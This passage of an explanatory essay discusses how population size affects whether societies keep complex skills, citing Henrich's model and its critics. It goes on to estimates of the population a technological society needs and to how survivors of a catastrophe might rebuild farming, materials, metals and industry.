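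Farming societies seem to fit the prediction better than hunter-gatherers. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself found the link in a sample of 40 groups of farmers and herders. In that study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But a review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), found that more than two-thirds of all the tests did not support the idea.

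Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that most of these tests measured the wrong population. The model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a tribe if the tribe has close contact with its neighbours. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because unless researchers measure contact separately, they can always explain a small group's complex tools by assuming it was well connected. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) treats contact as a cause in its own right, because contact lets people combine what different groups know.

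Experiments can control who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*) into groups of two, four, eight or 16. They showed everyone how to draw a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net on a computer. The students then had 15 turns and could look at other group members' designs between turns. Larger groups were better at keeping the net and improving the arrowhead. Also in 2013, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others had ten "generations" of students pass down image-editing and knot-tying skills. Students who could learn from five people did better than those who could learn from only one.

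Andersson and Read reanalysed Derex's data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. A paper-plane experiment also went against the theory. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), planes flew further over successive generations when each participant saw one earlier maker's planes, but not when they saw the planes of two or four. The researchers suspected that participants could not keep so many designs in mind. An apprentice with years to learn would have less trouble remembering them than a student with a few minutes. Even so, the results suggest that a larger group helps only if learners can tell whose work to copy.

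### Learning from parents

The model's most doubtful assumption is that every learner can find and copy the best expert. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which hunter-gatherers learned mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or copied whatever most people did, population size had no reliable effect on skill.

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, had defended the assumption that every learner can copy the best expert against similar criticism from Dwight Read. Such access makes a skill easier to keep, so a small group that loses the skill even then would certainly lose it with worse teachers. In his 2004 paper, Henrich also let some learners copy their parents. If a share p of learners copy the best expert, the change in skill is p times the earlier formula, so the critical population stays the same unless p is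 zero. The 2016 reply adds that people in many societies learn from a parent first and switch later if they see somebody better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

The result that the critical population is constant also assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they instead lose as much as when they copy an expert, the change in skill is −α + β(0.577 + p ln N), and the critical population is e^((α/β − 0.577)/p). When α/β is 7 and half the learners copy the best expert, the critical population rises from 616 to about 380,000. Foragers keep up complicated crafts in far smaller groups, so either their crafts must have a much lower α/β or most of their learners must find good teachers.

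Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population has a much smaller effect if a skill's complexity is defined by how many of its parts depend on one another, rather than by how hard it is to copy. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that small, isolated groups are at greater risk of losing crafts, but it does not support any particular number of people needed to keep them.

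### What libraries change

Neither the Tasmanians nor the Inughuit had books, and a model of people who learn by watching may not apply to people who can read. Henrich insisted that "skill" in the model includes knowledge passed on in words. Listeners misunderstand, as watchers do, and they also pay attention to what an expert does. If an expert recommends one wood for arrows but uses another, learners tend to use the wood the expert uses. Readers cannot see what the writer did, as the British laser builders discovered.

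In the model, a generation can learn only from the best expert alive, so any skill lost in one generation lowers the starting point for the next. Books let people learn from the best expert of any generation. A reader can also look up a forgotten step, which lowers α. If books reduce a craft's ratio of α to β from 9 to 7, its critical population falls from 4,550 to 616. The gain would be smaller if everyone learned from the same manual and their results became more alike, because that would lower β too. If both halved, the critical population would not change.

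Engineers can also improve a process by planning experiments, as TISCO did for its pen-tip steel, instead of waiting for a lucky mistake. The model has no term for deliberate research.

Specialisation works in the other direction because it reduces N. In a society where everyone builds canoes, N is a large part of the adult population, but in an industrial society it is the number of people in one speciality, which may be tiny. If the 50 or so American nuclear weapons designers of the Cold War could have learned only by copying one another, the model predicts they would have lost any skill with a ratio above about 4.5. But they kept designing weapons for decades with the help of records, computers, tests and long apprenticeships. After a catastrophe that killed most specialists but spared the libraries, Henrich's model would apply to the know-how that survivors could not get from books.

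### From 22 settlers to a billion people

Published estimates of how many people a technological society needs run from 22 to a billion. They disagree mainly because they answer different questions.

In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that 110 settlers could survive on Mars without further supplies from Earth. He compared the hours of work that survival would take with the hours the settlers could work. Some jobs, such as looking after a power plant, take nearly as long for ten people as for a hundred, so each person in a larger group has less of this work to do. For illustration, suppose these shared jobs take 1,000 hours a week, each settler needs another 30 hours of work for their own food and upkeep, and nobody can work more than 40. Each settler then has at most ten hours a week for the shared jobs, so the settlement needs at least 100 people.

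Salotti's 110 settlers would make what they need to stay alive, but not modern phones. Even with enough working hours, they might not know how to do every job. A 2023 simulation by Anamaria Berea and colleagues produced a smaller figure of 22, but its Martian mining settlement received supplies from Earth.

Geneticists and anthropologists have asked how many people a population needs to avoid inbreeding. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist, estimated in 2014 that a spaceship on a voyage of several generations should carry between 14,000 and 44,000 people. His estimate doesn't cover how many people it would take to preserve technical knowledge, such as how to make a transistor.

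In a 2010 blog post, the novelist Charles Stross guessed that it would take more than 100 million but fewer than a billion people to maintain the present level of technology without improving it. His figure has to include the people who run every industry and those who feed, teach and nurse them.

| Estimate | People | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Berea and colleagues | 22 | Keep a mining settlement on Mars going with supplies from Earth |
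| Career-hours minimum | 56 to 250 | Know 1,000 specialities between them |
| Salotti | 110 | Do the work needed to survive on Mars without supplies |
| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Stay genetically healthy on a long voyage |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Run the present industrial system |

A short formula shows how to get from a few hundred people to Stross's figure. Let S be the number of specialities, H the number of people who practise each one, and w the share of the population who work in them. If nobody practises two specialities,

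population = S × H / w

In the next table, w is one in five, and the rest of the population are children, retired people, farmers, nurses and others. Two of the H values are the critical populations for ratios of 7 and 9.

| Specialities | People practising each | Population needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 616 | 3.1 million |
| 10,000 | 616 | 31 million |
| 10,000 | 4,550 | 228 million |

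Only the last row reaches Stross's range. The inputs are guesses, and a society could manage with fewer people if some practised two specialities or if good records kept H low. But even the first row gives a population the size of a city, because specialists cannot stay in practice at many trades.

### What to rebuild first

A small group of survivors could not work on 1,000 specialities at once. In *The Knowledge* (2014), the British astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell sets out an order in which they might recover the most useful ones. They would first live on what was left in shops and warehouses, a stage he calls the grace period. During that time they would have to start farming and look for seed that breeds true, since many modern hybrid crops do not.

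The materials that other crafts depend on come after food. Charcoal has to come early because it burns hotter than wood. With it, people can heat limestone to about 900°C to make quicklime, which goes into mortar and improves acid soils. Quicklime and water turn the soda or potash in plant ash into a strong alkali, which makes soap when boiled with fat. Sand melted with soda and lime makes glass. Each product makes several later ones possible, and the order depends more on this than on when people first invented them.

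Machine tools work the same way. The American hobbyist David Gingery described in a series of books how to build a metal workshop from scrap. He started with a charcoal furnace and used sand moulds to cast the parts of a lathe, a machine that shapes metal by turning it against a cutting tool. He then used the lathe to make parts for the other machines.

Dartnell also thinks survivors could skip stages of technological development. People who know about germs can boil surgical instruments long before they can make a microscope. They could also have electricity early by salvaging generators, as people in the Bosnian town of Goražde did under siege in the 1990s. The townspeople moored home-made paddle wheels in the river and connected them to old motors and car alternators.

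Knowing the order does not give anyone the skills, as Thomas Thwaites found with his toaster. Farming would also leave few people free to practise. If half of a community of 1,000 can do a full day's work, and four in five of those have to farm, only 100 are left for every other craft, including medicine and teaching. Split evenly among 20 crafts, that would be five people in each. At least at first, better harvests would therefore help metalworking more than another book about metal, because they would free more people from farming.

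### Why recovery looks likely

In a 2020 essay, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether humans could go extinct in the decades after a catastrophe that killed 50, 90 or 99.99 percent of people. She thought extinction very unlikely even in the worst case, which would leave about 800,000 survivors, because they would be spread across many places, could eat stored food for a time, and would include people who could farm or fish.

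Having many separate groups makes it much more likely that at least one survives. If each of 100 groups had only a one in ten chance of surviving, and their fates were independent, the chance of all of them failing would be about 1 in 38,000. A nuclear winter or a lasting disease would threaten every group at once, so the real chance would be higher.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that if a catastrophe killed 99 percent of people, the survivors would probably regain industrial technology. The 80 million left would be roughly as many people as lived 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, but they would have domesticated crops, metal tools and libraries. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests that it was not a fluke. MacAskill also notes that the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, yet Europe did not lose its main technologies,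 and that Hiroshima recovered from the atomic bomb.

These cases are less reassuring than they look. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it. The Black Death left far more than 1 percent of people alive, and in a medieval village many people knew the same few trades. The industrial revolution is a weaker precedent than farming, because it began only once, in Britain, and other countries learned from that example. Survivors would know that industry is possible, which would help, but they would not know how long rebuilding it would take.

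Most of the disagreement is about time. Greece regained writing and Britain regained the potter's wheel, but only after centuries. These cases are reassuring about whether humanity would ever recover, but not about whether the survivors' grandchildren would have antibiotics.

### Fuel, metals and customers

Britain industrialised with easily reached coal, and people have since burned much of it. In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible. MacAskill also considers the loss of easily reached fossil fuels a serious threat to recovery and a reason to leave some coal in the ground.

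Some coal remains near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle open-pit mine in Wyoming has recently produced about 60 million tons a year, around four times as much as all of Britain mined in 1800. But it uses enormous electric shovels, and people with hand tools would extract far less.

Charcoal could replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil's industry, and a small population would find it much easier to grow enough wood for this. Suppose a tonne of iron takes 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, each tonne of charcoal takes four tonnes of wood, and a hectare of forest grows five tonnes of wood a year. Each tonne of iron then needs a year's growth from 0.56 hectares. If 80 million survivors used steel at today's rate of about 200 kilograms a person each year, they would need about 90,000 square kilometres of forest, roughly the area of Portugal. Eight billion people would need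 nearly the area of China. The survivors would also want wood for heating, building and glassmaking.

Survivors would have even less trouble with common metals. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but the metal is now in buildings, vehicles and cables. If there are about four tonnes of steel in use for each person today, 1 percent of the population would inherit about 400 tonnes each. Rust would destroy some of it, but survivors could melt down the rest. Other metals would be harder to recover because they are often mixed in tiny amounts, as in a phone, and separating them takes a chemical industry.

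Scale is the hardest problem for advanced products, especially for a small population. Suppose a chip factory processes 30,000 wafers a month and gets 600 phone processors from each, or 216 million processors a year. If people replace their phones every three years, the factory needs about 650 million customers to run at full capacity. A society of one million would buy a third of a million phones a year. The factory could make the processors for those in about half a day, but it would still need engineers, purified chemicals and spare parts for the rest of the year.

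Potters in post-Roman Britain also had too few customers. A small society would do better to make simple chips in small numbers, as Sam Zeloof did in a garage, though unlike him it would first have to make its own silicon wafers. Intel's first processor ran a desk calculator, and survivors would have some use for a chip like that long before they had 650 million customers.
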